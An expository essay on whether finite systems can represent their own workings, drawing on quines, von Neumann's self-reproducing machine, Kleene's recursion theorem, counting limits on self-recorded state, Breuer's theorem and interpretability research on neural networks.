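# Self-interpretability: can a system with finite capacity represent its own internal mechanisms?

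## What it would mean for a system to represent itself

Self-interpretability is a system's ability to represent and explain its own internal workings. The system may be a computer program, a brain or an artificial neural network. Each has finite storage and has to keep any explanation of itself in the same parts that need explaining, which appears to limit how much of itself it can explain.

The best-known statement of this limit is about the brain: "If the human brain were so simple that we could understand it ..." The quotation researcher O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced it to *The Biological Origin of Human Values*, a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, where it heads the chapter "Mysteries of the Mind". Pugh credited it to Emerson M. Pugh and explained in a footnote that this was his father, speaking around 1938. O'Toole found nothing earlier in print, so the date depends on the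 son's word. The father was almost certainly the physicist Emerson Martindale Pugh (1896–1981), who taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology from 1920 to 1965, according to the archival record SNAC's *Pugh, Emerson M*. Smith, in *Comments on AI Quotes*, credits an IBM engineer of the same name, but the middle initial and the date both point to the physicist. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* lists paraphrases attributed to Lyall Watson, Pat Bahn and Ian Stewart.

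The reasoning behind the saying is that understanding a thing means holding a description of it, and a description takes up room. When a thing describes itself, the description has to fit inside it. A bigger brain has more room but also more parts to describe, so growth does not obviously help. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued along similar lines in 1952. The argument depends largely on the word "understand", which can mean at least four things.

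### Four kinds of self-knowledge

A system can represent itself in several ways, and having one does not guarantee the others. It can hold a copy of its mechanism, the lasting structure that produces its behaviour, such as a program's code, a brain's wiring or a network's connection strengths. It can hold a copy of its current state, meaning the values of all its parts at a given moment while it runs. It can represent the role of each part, meaning what that part contributes to the behaviour. And it can predict what it will do with a given input.

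In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the bare chip under a microscope and recovered the complete wiring of its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulator is accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and it produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording therefore had an exact copy of the mechanism and a full record of its state, and they could predict whatever the chip would do by running the simulation.

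They then used standard neuroscience methods to find out what the parts did. In one experiment they disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors mattered for only one game. It would be a mistake to call one of these the Donkey Kong transistor, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and a particular game happens to need only some of those operations.

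Engineers know what each part of the chip does. One section fetches the next instruction, another decodes it, registers hold bytes and an arithmetic unit adds them. Most computer science undergraduates learn this, yet Jonas and Kording could not recover it from the wiring, the state and the simulation. Their methods were partly at fault. They note that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of running whole games. But they could store as much data as they liked, so lack of storage cannot have been what stopped them.

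Someone can also predict a system's behaviour without knowing anything about its mechanism. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, although the game can unfold in 255,168 ways. Anyone who knows that a machine follows those rules can predict its moves, even with no knowledge of its circuits. Lillicrap and Kording knew of no comparably short set of rules for Go, so predicting from a few rules may work only for some behaviours.

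The reverse case is an agent that knows the exact laws and starting conditions of its world, itself included, but lacks the computation to work out the consequences more than roughly. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty. They also describe a problem for self-prediction. A system that acts on its own predictions can respond to each one by doing something else, in which case no prediction it makes of its own action can be right, however much computing capacity it has.

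### What counts as explaining a part

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides explaining an artificial network into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. The description covers both what activates the part and what its activity changes elsewhere. Jonas and Kording mention a demanding test of such descriptions, whether someone could use them to build a working synthetic replacement for the part.

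A copy made without understanding the original would also pass that last test, so being able to replace the original is not enough to make something an explanation. Suppose one connection in a network has a strength of 0.37. A copy of the network has the same number in the same position, but someone who doesn't know what the connection is for won't learn it from the copy. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording described researchers in this situation, who could list every connection strength and elementary operation in a trained image classifier but could not say how it told a cat from a dog.

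Shrinking the copy does not help by itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that good explanations compress because they exploit regularities, but that a zip file need not provide more understanding than the original file. They also set two standards for an explanation. Behavioural faithfulness requires it to give the same outputs as the system, while explanatory faithfulness, the stronger standard, also requires it to match the steps in between. A printed multiplication table agrees with a person doing long multiplication on every answer it contains, but it does not show how the person got those answers.

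The length of an explanation depends on how precise it has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim that one can only interpret a network at some chosen scale of precision. "It adds two numbers" is a short explanation of an adder, and one that also covers the adder's timing and faults is much longer. Which is good enough depends on what the reader wants to use it for.

### Counting the bits

Suppose a system has N parts, and explaining one part to the chosen precision takes r bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. A list that explains every part separately takes N × r bits. If each part can store s bits, the whole system can store N × s bits, so the list fits only if r is no larger than s. The condition doesn't depend on N, because adding parts increases the list's length and the system's storage in the same proportion. If only a fraction f of the storage is available for the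 list because the system needs the rest for its ordinary work, the condition becomes r ≤ f × s.

Recording a connection means identifying the part it leads to. Picking out one part among N takes about log₂ N bits, since each bit halves the number of candidates. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) puts the figure at about 37 bits for the human brain, which has 10¹¹ neurons. If every neuron has k connections, the full list takes k × log₂ N bits per neuron and kN × log₂ N bits in total, a formula that *Scaling in Colloidal and Biological Networks* takes from Barabási and Barabási. The wiring can also be recorded as a grid with a row and a column for each neuron and a yes or no in every cell. This takes N × N bits, nearly all of which mark absent connections, and *Cellular computation and cognition* treats it as workable only for very small nervous systems.

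For example, a toy system might have 16 units that can each store 8 bits, with fixed wiring from each unit to three others. Its memory is 16 × 8 = 128 bits, and the address of one unit takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

| Self-description | Calculation | Bits | Fits in 128 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of each unit, picked from a menu of 32 | 16 × 5 | 80 | Yes, with 48 to spare |
| Role of each unit, in 12 bits of its own | 16 × 12 | 192 | No |
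| Current state of every unit | 16 × 8 | 128 | Only by filling the memory |
| Wiring, as a list of addresses | 16 × 3 × 4 | 192 | No |
| Wiring, as a yes-or-no grid | 16 × 16 | 256 | No |

Only the menu of roles leaves the system any memory to work with, and its 80 bits do not include the meanings of the 32 entries. Those meanings must be stored elsewhere in the system or known by whoever reads the list. Describing the wiring takes more bits per unit as the system grows. In a system of a million such units, an address takes about 20 bits, so a unit's three connections take about 60 bits to describe, while each unit still stores only 8.

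These wiring figures assume that the connections follow no pattern. If the 16 units instead form a four-by-four grid that wraps around at the edges, and each unit connects to its four nearest neighbours, the address list takes 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 bits, even though this sentence's description of the grid already specifies every connection. Zador uses a grid of this kind to show that a short rule can specify the wiring of a very large number of neurons, though he grants that such a nervous system would probably not be very interesting. N × r is therefore the number of bits needed for a list with a separate entry for every part, and a description that exploits a pattern can be shorter.

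### Royce's map of England

An older objection holds that a complete self-description could never be finished, regardless of how many bits a part can store. The standard illustration comes from Josiah Royce (1855–1916), whose Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes him as the leading American proponent of absolute idealism. He gave it in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, a supplementary essay to *The World and the Individual* that is available in the Gifford Archives.

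Royce imagines someone drawing a map of England on a levelled patch of English ground. If the map must show every contour and marking on the surface of England, it must contain a picture of itself, because the map is one of those markings. That picture must also be exact, so it must contain a picture of itself too, and the series has no end. If the series stopped at a map with no further map inside it, the original map would not meet the requirement.

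In a physical map, the series ends after very few steps. England is about 600 kilometres long, so a map of it at a scale of one to a million is 60 centimetres long. The map's image of itself is 0.6 micrometres long, and the image inside that one would have to be smaller than an atom.

Royce used the map as an example of the infinite, not as a proof that self-representation is impossible. He took his definition from the mathematician Richard Dedekind: a system is infinite when all its elements can be paired one to one with the elements of only a part of it. The whole numbers are infinite in this sense because pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on matches all of them with the even numbers alone. A finite system cannot be paired this way, since 16 units cannot be matched one to one with 8 of them. Demski and Garrabrant reach a similar conclusion about agents. They argue that an agent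 cannot hold a fully detailed model of the world, because the model would have to include every detail of the agent and would then be as big as the agent.

Both arguments assume an exact copy, laid out element by element inside the original. Royce states that the regress arises only if the copy must be exact. A map that marks its own location with a small rectangle labelled "this map" needs nothing inside the rectangle. Self-printing programs avoid the regress differently, by printing their full text without ever holding a finished copy of it inside themselves.

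### Artificial neural networks

Artificial neural networks are convenient for studying these questions because researchers can read every number in them exactly and change any of them. A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, which sets the strength of that connection. It then adds up the products and a constant, called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. The most common function is max(0, z), which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged (Freeborn, 2026, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*). For example, if a unit has weights of 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 1, inputs of 3 and 1 give 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, so the activation is 0.5. Inputs of 3 and 2 give 1.5 − 4 + 1 = −1.5, so the activation is 0.

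An image of 28 by 28 pixels enters such a network as 784 numbers. If the next layer has 100 units, each connected to every pixel, that layer has 78,400 weights. A weight's position in the table identifies its connection, so the layer doesn't need log₂ N bits per link to store addresses. A training procedure adjusts the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word).

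In an ordinary trained network, the mechanism consists of the layout of the layers and the weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. The state consists of the activations, which change with every input. Neither the weights nor the activations are labelled with the roles they play. Researchers first looked for roles in single units. Some units respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers began looking for features, which are directions in a layer's activations that stand for one recognisable property. In a layer of two units, any pair of activations is a point on a plane. If a feature is the direction (0.6, 0.8), its amount is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. Activations of 3 and 4 give an amount of 5, which neither unit alone determines.

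*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings of "feature": a single unit, a direction, an entry in the list that a sparse autoencoder learns, and a node in a circuit (a subnetwork that produces a particular behaviour). A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that splits activations into a large list of features, few of them active at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that other lists are possible for the same activations. The N in N × r, like r, is therefore partly the investigator's choice, because it depends on how they divide up the network before counting.

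## Programs and machines that contain their own description

A quine is a program that prints its own complete text. The writer Douglas Hofstadter named such programs after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Under the rule in *Quine Programs*, a quine has to compute its text without stepping outside itself, so it can't open its own file and print the contents. An empty file prints nothing, which matches its text, but using one is also cheating. According to *Quines*, an entry based on an empty file still won a prize in the 1994 International Obfuscated C Code Contest. The contest's rules now forbid such entries.

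Putting a program's whole text inside a print command does not produce a quine. In the programming language Python, the command `print('hello')` prints the word hello. A program of this form contains everything it prints, plus the word "print", two brackets and two quotation marks, so it is always at least nine characters longer than its output. Adding the missing characters inside the quotation marks also lengthens the program, so the output is still too short. Royce's map had the same problem, since every picture of the map needed another picture inside it.

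The following program succeeds. Arbital, an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, credits it to the researcher Nate Soares.

```
template = 'template = {hole}\nprint(template.format(hole=repr(template)))'
print(template.format(hole=repr(template)))
```

The first line stores a draft of the whole program as text under the name `template`. In this text, `\n` stands for a line break, and `{hole}` marks the one gap, where the stored text itself belongs.

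The second line fills the gap and prints the result. The function `repr` returns the stored text as a programmer would type it, in quotation marks and with the line break written as `\n`. The function `format` then puts this typed form in place of `{hole}`. The printout therefore starts with `template = ` and the stored text in quotation marks, which is the program's first line. The rest of the draft follows after a line break, without quotation marks, and is the program's second line.

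The regress stops because the program uses the same text twice, once as instructions for what to print and once as data to copy without interpreting it. The gap needs only a marker and a rule for filling it, not a finished copy of the program. Python does assemble the full text in working memory just before printing it, but a slightly longer program could avoid this by printing the pieces one after another.

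### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann used this device in a design for a machine that builds copies of itself. He presented it in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, and his editor Arthur Burks published them after his death. Von Neumann (1966) explains in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* that a machine that makes another seems to need a complete description of the product as well as rules for assembling it, so it should always be more complicated than anything it makes. Yet living things reproduce, and their descendants have become more elaborate over time.

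His machine floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts, including girders, contracting muscles, organs that weld or cut, and logical switches. *From Idea to Reality* quotes his advice to choose parts that are neither too large nor too small, since a machine that only had to join two ready-made halves would prove very little. A description of a machine X, written φ(X), is a chain of girders in which a joint with a side piece stands for one and a bare joint for zero.

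The machine has three units:

- The constructor A reads φ(X) and builds X, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier B takes any description and turns it into two identical ones, without acting on its contents.
- The controller C first has B copy φ(X), then has A build X from one of the copies, and finally ties the other copy to X and cuts both loose.

Now let X be the machine A + B + C itself. Given φ(A + B + C), the machine builds another A + B + C and attaches φ(A + B + C) to it, so the offspring can do the same. The parent has no description left at the end, but Burks notes that it would keep one if B made three copies. Von Neumann denied that this was circular, because he had defined all three units for an arbitrary X before substituting the machine for X. The description covers only A, B and C, not the chain of girders that carries it. The offspring gets its chain through copying.

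Von Neumann also worked out how much room a description needs. In a later version of the design, the machine occupies a rectangle of cells on a grid, α cells wide and β cells high, and its description takes at least 2αβ + 12 cells. A machine of 100 by 100 cells would need at least 20,012 cells for its description, about twice its own size. The description cannot fit inside the machine, so von Neumann attached it outside the rectangle as a chain of cells. The system that contains its own description is therefore the machine together with this chain. The part that copies the description could stay the same size however long the description became, and von Neumann regarded this copying as the essential step.

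A machine might instead copy itself by examining its parts directly. In 1949 von Neumann objected on practical grounds that the parts connect in all directions, so it is hard to keep track of which ones the copier has already recorded. His deeper objection, in a manuscript from 1952–53, was that the copier has to stimulate a part and observe the reaction to find out what state it is in. In a working machine, this could set off other parts and change what the copier is trying to record. Copying from a description avoids this problem because the description doesn't change as the copier reads it. Von Neumann thought it very likely that any method of copying a machine directly, without a description, would run into logical paradoxes, though he didn't prove it.

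### Kleene's recursion theorem

A quine only prints its text. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result, his second recursion theorem: a program can obtain its own text and then compute anything from it that any program could compute from that text. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states it for programs with inputs. Write p(q, d) for the result of running program p on the inputs q and d. For every such p there is a program p* with one input, such that for every d

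p*(d) = p(p*, d).

On the left, p* runs as a program on d, while on the right its text is an input to p. A programmer can therefore write p as though someone will supply the finished program's text, and the theorem provides a version that supplies its own text. In the lecture notes *Recursion Theorem*, Hadzilacos (2025) compares this to an extra instruction, GetSelf, that a program can use anywhere.

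If p returns its first input, p* is a quine. If p compares its two inputs and returns 1 when they match and 0 when they don't, p* recognises its own text and rejects any other.

The proof takes two steps and needs one tool, a specialiser s. Given a two-input program q and a value x, the specialiser produces a one-input program s(q, x) that behaves like q with its first input fixed at x. In practice it only has to add a line to q that sets the first input to x. The first step is to write a program r with

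r(q, d) = p(s(q, q), d).

The second is to give r its own text as the fixed input, so that p* = s(r, r). Then

p*(d) = r(r, d) = p(s(r, r), d) = p(p*, d).

In Soares's quine, the second line corresponds to r and the quoted draft corresponds to r's text. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) matches the parts of a similar Python quine to von Neumann's constructor, copier and controller, and derives both the quine and the self-reproducing machine from Kleene's theorem.

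The theorem holds in every general-purpose programming language, even without a special feature for self-reference. It also extends to groups of programs. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) uses the extended form to construct programs that can each refer to the source code of all the others, for computers that need to check what software the others are running.

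None of this requires a program to look at itself. *A machine that prints its own description* points out that such a machine cannot actually see itself and only behaves as if it could. For example, if someone adds a third line, `print('hello')`, to Soares's program without updating the draft, the program prints its old two lines and then the word "hello". The printout omits the new line because the draft is accurate only if the programmer keeps it up to date.

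### What the description costs

Soares's quine is 119 characters long, and any code added to it takes up twice its own length, because each new line has to appear once in the program and once in the draft. Zhang and colleagues find the same doubling in self-describing programs generally. According to Jones, the program p* in Kleene's construction contains the instructions of p and of the specialiser, plus a quoted copy of both. If these instructions take P and S characters respectively, p* is roughly 2P + 2S characters long. S is the same for every p, because the specialiser handles long and short texts in the same way.

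Some languages let a program run a piece of stored text, and then the second copy becomes unnecessary:

```
s = 'print("s = %r\\nexec(s)" % s)'
exec(s)
```

The command `exec(s)` runs the text stored in `s` as code. That code prints `s = `, then the text of `s` in quotation marks where `%r` appears, then the line `exec(s)`. Any further code can go into `s` and needs to be written only once, because the program both runs and prints the text of `s`.

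| Extra code, in characters | Length with two copies | Length with one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 2,122 | 1,045 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,122 | 1,000,045 |

These figures leave out the extra character that some symbols, such as quotation marks, need inside quoted text. With one copy, self-description adds 45 characters regardless of the program's length. On a computer with fixed memory, the two-copy design would use up to half the memory for self-description, and the one-copy design would use almost none. The earlier objection that a bigger system has more to describe does not apply here, because each character of the program takes only one character to describe, and in the one-copy design it serves as its own description.

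The text is a complete description only if the language is taken as given. `exec` and `format` are part of the Python interpreter, a far longer program, and neither quine prints any of the interpreter's code. Von Neumann's description likewise does not explain how the muscles and switches work.

Jones describes Kleene's construction in a tiny language without loops or tests, where the quoted copies share the same place in memory. A program in this language obtains its own text in a fixed number of steps, regardless of the text's length.

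However, a program that runs its own text can be slow. Kleene's theorem lets a program compute a factorial, such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, by running its own text on the next smaller number. Jones recounts that when an earlier team tried this, the time grew exponentially with the number, because each level ran in an interpreter nested inside another interpreter. The team made the growth linear by adding a symbol to the language that stands for the text of the running program, which the interpreter has to keep available anyway.

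### The text and the running state

A 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, discusses how an artificial agent could reason about its own hardware. One of its footnotes states that no agent can represent itself completely, because it would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on forever. A commenter called this obviously false and cited quines as a counterexample. Others replied that a quine prints only its source code, not the contents of memory, the processor's registers or the voltages in the circuits. The defender of quines answered that every description stops at some level of detail, since otherwise even a model of the machine's quarks would not be enough.

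The footnote is wrong about mechanism. Its argument is Royce's regress, which a two-line program avoids by printing its own text. The critics are right that the printout omits the program's state. Two computers can run the same text on different inputs and have different contents in memory, and the text can't be used to tell them apart.

A program that prints its own text would also print a neural network's trained weights if its text included them, and those weights are part of the network's mechanism. This weakens one of the critics' examples, in which they argued that finding out why a network failed at a task requires the trained network in memory as well as the code for its units and learning rules. The program would still omit the activations that the network produced on the input where it failed.

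A program can recover some of its state by simulating itself. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own text for a limited number of steps. Nigel Cutland called this introspection in his 1980 textbook on computability. The limit is necessary because the simulation might otherwise never finish. A participant in the forum dispute proposed that a program could learn its full past state by simulating itself, provided it receives no outside input.

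Even then the simulation falls behind. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, the program has simulated only its first 100 steps after running for 1,000. Another reply on the forum suggested, more modestly, that an agent might be able to look up any one of its components when needed without representing all of them at once. That would be enough for many purposes, but it would not give the agent a complete record of itself at a single moment.

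### Reciting and understanding

Suppose a programmer adds the line `threshold = 0.37` to Soares's quine, in both the program and the draft, and nothing uses this number. The program still prints the line accurately, and the quine works as before if the programmer deletes it from both places. The printout is a perfect copy of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that this line is unused or that the last line does all the printing. The wiring diagram of Jonas and Kording's microprocessor also left out the role of each part.

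In a separate LessWrong thread on this point, one commenter cited quines as programs that know their full source code. Another objected that quining has nothing to do with understanding, because a printout of the exact state of every neuron in one's brain would explain nothing until someone analysed it at a higher level of abstraction. The objector also quoted the novelist Greg Egan on a seed that grows into a mind, where the only reliable way to predict what a mutation will do is usually to grow the seed and see. Another participant complained that a sceptic had not understood what quines can do.

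The objector is right about a program that only prints itself. But Kleene's theorem also allows a program to analyze its own text. For example, it could search the text for names that it stores but never uses, and it would find `threshold`. Someone has to write that search, though, and it would work equally well on other programs. Self-reference gives the program access to its text but no special skill in interpreting it, so an outsider running the same search on the same printout would find just as much.

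The University of Waterloo's course notes, *Recursion Theorem*, summarize Kleene's result as "Every Turing machine can obtain its own description". A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. The notes then apply the theorem to undecidable questions, which no program can answer in every case.

A standard example is whether a program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always answer this correctly from a program's text. Someone could then write a program that obtains its own text, runs H on it, and then loops forever if H predicts that it will stop and stops if H predicts that it won't. H would be wrong about this program, so H cannot exist. The argument rules out a method that works for all programs, but many individual programs are still easy to understand, including both quines above.

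Von Neumann suspected that explanations might also become too long to be useful. His example was recognising triangles. Three straight lines are easy to describe, but people also recognise triangles that have curved sides, have only their corners marked or are just shaded areas, and each such case makes the description longer. In a 1948 talk he suggested that in such matters a real object might "constitute the simplest description of itself". The simplest description of the human ability to see resemblances would then be the wiring of the visual part of the brain.

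He linked this idea to a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Burks could not work out which theorem he meant and wrote to Gödel to ask. Gödel replied that one of his results shows that describing what a mechanism does can require more abstract terms than describing the mechanism itself. But this implies nothing about how many symbols each description needs, and the description of what the mechanism does may well be shorter.

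Gödel thought a universal Turing machine might be a better illustration. Such a machine can imitate any other machine when given a description of it. No procedure predicts everything a universal machine will do, so a complete account of its behaviour would have to list infinitely many cases, even though the machine's description is finite. For ordinary finite objects, von Neumann's remark remains a conjecture. Where it is true, a printout of the mechanism is the shortest complete account of what the mechanism does.

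## A finite machine inspecting its own complete state

A quine's printout leaves out the values that the computer holds in memory while the program runs. To record those values too, a machine needs somewhere to store them. Suppose a machine has n bits of memory and reserves m of them, fewer than n, for a record of its own complete state. The machine has 2ⁿ possible states, but the record can take only 2ᵐ forms, so at least two states must share a record. Someone who reads only that record cannot tell which of those states the machine was in.

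The proof holds for any method of making the record. Compressing the state or computing for longer does not help, because the result is still one of only 2ᵐ records. On average, 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ states share each record. For example, if a 1,000-bit machine uses 990 bits for its record and the other ten for computation, each record stands for 1,024 states on average.

A machine with three bits, A, B and C, has eight states, few enough to check in full. Suppose it reads all three bits and then writes its record into B and C, which can hold four different records. The table shows three rules it could use to choose the record.

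| State (ABC) | Record A and B | Record whether A differs from B, and B from C | Record the number of ones, in binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 001 | 00 | 01 | 01 |
| 010 | 01 | 11 | 01 |
| 011 | 01 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 01 |
| 101 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 | 01 | 10 |
| 111 | 11 | 00 | 11 |

The first rule gives 000 and 001 the same record, and the second does the same for 000 and 111. The third identifies 000 and 111 uniquely but puts the other six states into two groups of three. Each rule preserves some facts exactly, and the machine could record any one of the three bits, but it cannot record all three at once.

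The record also goes out of date as soon as the machine writes it. Under the first rule, a machine in state 011 writes 01 into B and C, which puts it in state 001. The record gives B as 1, but B is now 0. If m equals n, the counting proof no longer applies, but the record then fills the machine's whole memory.

### Machines that use few of their states

The proof counts every state the machine could be in, but some machines never visit most of them. Suppose the three-bit machine only moves between 000, 011, 101 and 110. The number of ones is then always even, so A and B determine C, and two bits are enough to record the complete state. In general, a machine that visits K states needs log₂ K bits, rounded up to a whole number, to record which one it is in. A 1,000-bit machine that visits only a million states needs 20 bits.

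Turning those 20 bits back into a state requires a key. For the three-bit machine, the key is the rule that the number of ones is even. If the million states follow no rule, the key has to list them all at 1,000 bits each, which takes a billion bits, a million times the machine's memory.

If a machine starts from a known state and receives no outside input, a step counter can be a complete record. The program determines everything the machine does, so "step 4,812" identifies one state. Recovering that state from the step number requires running the program again from the start, which takes time and memory. If the machine does receive outside input, the record must also include that input.

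### Breuer's theorem on self-measurement

The counting argument works only if the number of states is finite. A pendulum's angle, for example, can take infinitely many values. An infinite collection can be matched one to one with a part of itself, as the whole numbers are matched with the even numbers in Royce's example. Counting alone therefore does not rule out that an observer with infinitely many possible states could record a larger system that includes it.

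Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds whether the system is classical or quantum, and whether it evolves deterministically or randomly.

The theorem can be explained without counting. Anything an observer learns must affect its own condition, such as the position of a pointer or the contents of a memory. If two states of the whole system differ only outside the observer, the observer's condition is the same in both, so it has the same information and cannot tell them apart. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the theorem in this form and adds that at least one such pair exists in every nontrivial case. For classical systems, *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* gives the same reason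 as the counting proof, which is that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) than the whole system.

In the three-bit machine, bits B and C make up the observer. States 000 and 100 differ only in A, so the observer's bits are 00 in both. The theorem does not apply to the machine whose number of ones is always even, because A cannot change there unless B or C changes too.

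Breuer's theorem applies only to the present states of a system that contains the observer. An observer can still hold an accurate record of an earlier state, and the theorem does not stop an outsider from measuring the whole system. It also does not show that the observer misses much, since one pair of states that the observer cannot tell apart is enough to satisfy it. Breuer also concludes that an observer cannot measure the quantum correlations between itself and an outside system.

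Another obstacle is that looking at a thing can change it, as von Neumann feared when he considered a machine that copies itself by examining its parts. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, derives a limit on self-inspection from the assumption that a measurement always alters its object. In classical physics the alteration can be as small as one likes. In Svozil's example, a very light pendulum measures a very heavy one coupled to it. In quantum physics the alteration has a minimum size, because the instrument and the object must exchange at least one quantum. This obstacle has little practical effect on an ordinary computer, which can read a stored bit without flipping it, and the three-bit machine lost its old state only because it had nowhere else to write.

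### Monitoring the monitor

An engineer could leave the original machine alone and attach a separate monitor with its own memory. The enlarged machine then includes the monitor, and recording its complete state requires a second monitor to watch the first, then a third, and so on. The cost depends on how much detail each monitor keeps. If the original machine has size 1 and each monitor is a fraction f of the size of what it watches, the total is

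1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f), for f smaller than 1.

With f = 0.1, the total is about 1.11 times the size of the original machine, so an endless series of monitors adds only about 11 percent. With f = 0.5 the machine doubles in size, and with f = 0.9 it grows tenfold. An exact copy requires f = 1, which makes every layer as large as the original and the total infinite.

In a real machine, the series soon ends because a monitor can't be smaller than one bit. With f = 1/10, a 1,000-bit machine has monitors of 100 bits, 10 bits and 1 bit, and the last bit is unmonitored. A single monitor that also monitors itself leaves nothing unmonitored. Let M be its size as a multiple of the machine's size. The monitor must be a fraction f of the machine and monitor combined, so M = f(1 + M). This gives M = f/(1 − f) and the same total as before, 1/(1 − f). For the 1,000-bit machine, the monitor takes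 about 111 bits. With f = 1, the equation becomes M = 1 + M, which has no finite solution.

The monitors need few resources because they leave out most of the state. The counting proof shows that a 100-bit record of a 1,000-bit state stands for 2⁹⁰⁰ states on average. Such a record can still be useful. In the error-correcting code that Richard Hamming published in 1950, each check bit records whether the number of ones in a group of bits is odd or even. The groups overlap so that each bit belongs to a different combination of groups. If one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies it, even if it is a check bit. Ten check bits can protect 1,000 bits of data, which adds 1 percent to the storage needed. The correction is reliable only if at most one bit has flipped, and the checks don't reveal what any of the bits are for.

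The rule "add another monitor of the same design" describes the mechanism of the whole endless series without anyone having to build it, just as people understand the whole numbers by knowing how to get the next one. But no rule about a monitor's design can supply its current state, which depends on what it is watching at that moment.

### Predicting one's own next move

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and momentum of every particle, and could therefore calculate the entire future. In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no predictor inside the physical world could do this, because it could not fully predict itself. Takács writes in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Popper identified a physical obstacle and a logical one.

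The physical obstacle arises when a predictor affects what it is predicting, because it must then forecast its own behaviour as well. Popper based the logical obstacle on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that a calculating machine will encounter questions about its own information that it cannot settle. He argued that the machine cannot predict how it will respond to them. This second argument is weaker, because an engineer could make the machine print an error message whenever it encounters such a question, which would make its response predictable.

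Takács illustrates the physical obstacle with an example adapted from the neuroscientist Donald MacKay. Peter's brain works like clockwork, and a computer with complete data on it calculates what he will decide. When Peter reads the prediction on a screen, his brain changes, so the data are out of date and he needs a new calculation. Reading the new result changes his brain again. Takács concludes that Peter can never predict his own decision.

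That conclusion is too strong, because a changed brain can still make the same decision. If the screen shows that Peter will order coffee, he may read this and order coffee anyway, so the prediction comes true. Whether it does depends on how reading the prediction affects his choice.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light that receives a prediction of which one it will flash. The box could respond in four ways. It could always flash red or always flash green, whatever the prediction, and a predictor could get either case right. If it always flashed the predicted colour, either prediction would be correct. Only a box that always flashes the colour that wasn't predicted makes every prediction false.

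Ismael's box is of this last kind, and it needs hardly any memory or intelligence. A faster or more powerful predictor would not help, because the box responds to the announcement. But someone who knows what the predictor will announce can write the correct colour in a sealed envelope, as long as the box never receives it. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, therefore takes the puzzle to show only that nobody can make a prediction and at the same time act to disprove it. This seems right for the box, but the limit still matters for the agents that Demski and Garrabrant describe, which act on their predictions of themselves.

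Ismael also gives a reason why Laplace's intelligence could not exist inside the world. A list of past events, however long, does not determine what happens next, because Newton's laws allow a world with the same events plus something else that interferes. The predictor would have to know that its list was complete, and adding more events to the list cannot establish that. Under special relativity, some influences on a future event always come from places whose signals have not yet reached the predictor. A larger memory would not remove this limit, because the predictor lacks access to the information.

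### Simulating a machine of the same size

Memory becomes an obstacle when a machine tries to predict itself by simulation. To simulate an arbitrary n-bit machine step by step, a simulator needs n bits for that machine's state and some more to keep track of its own work, so a simulator with only n bits doesn't have enough memory.

We can predict some machines without simulating them. If a machine only adds one to a number at every step, a single addition gives its state a million steps later. The argument against a universal halting test shows why such shortcuts cannot exist for every machine. Suppose a program P uses a fixed amount of memory and always predicts whether another program will answer yes or no. As before, a program D can run P on D's own text and give the opposite answer, so P is wrong about D. D needs only the memory that P uses, plus room for its own text and for reversing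 the answer.

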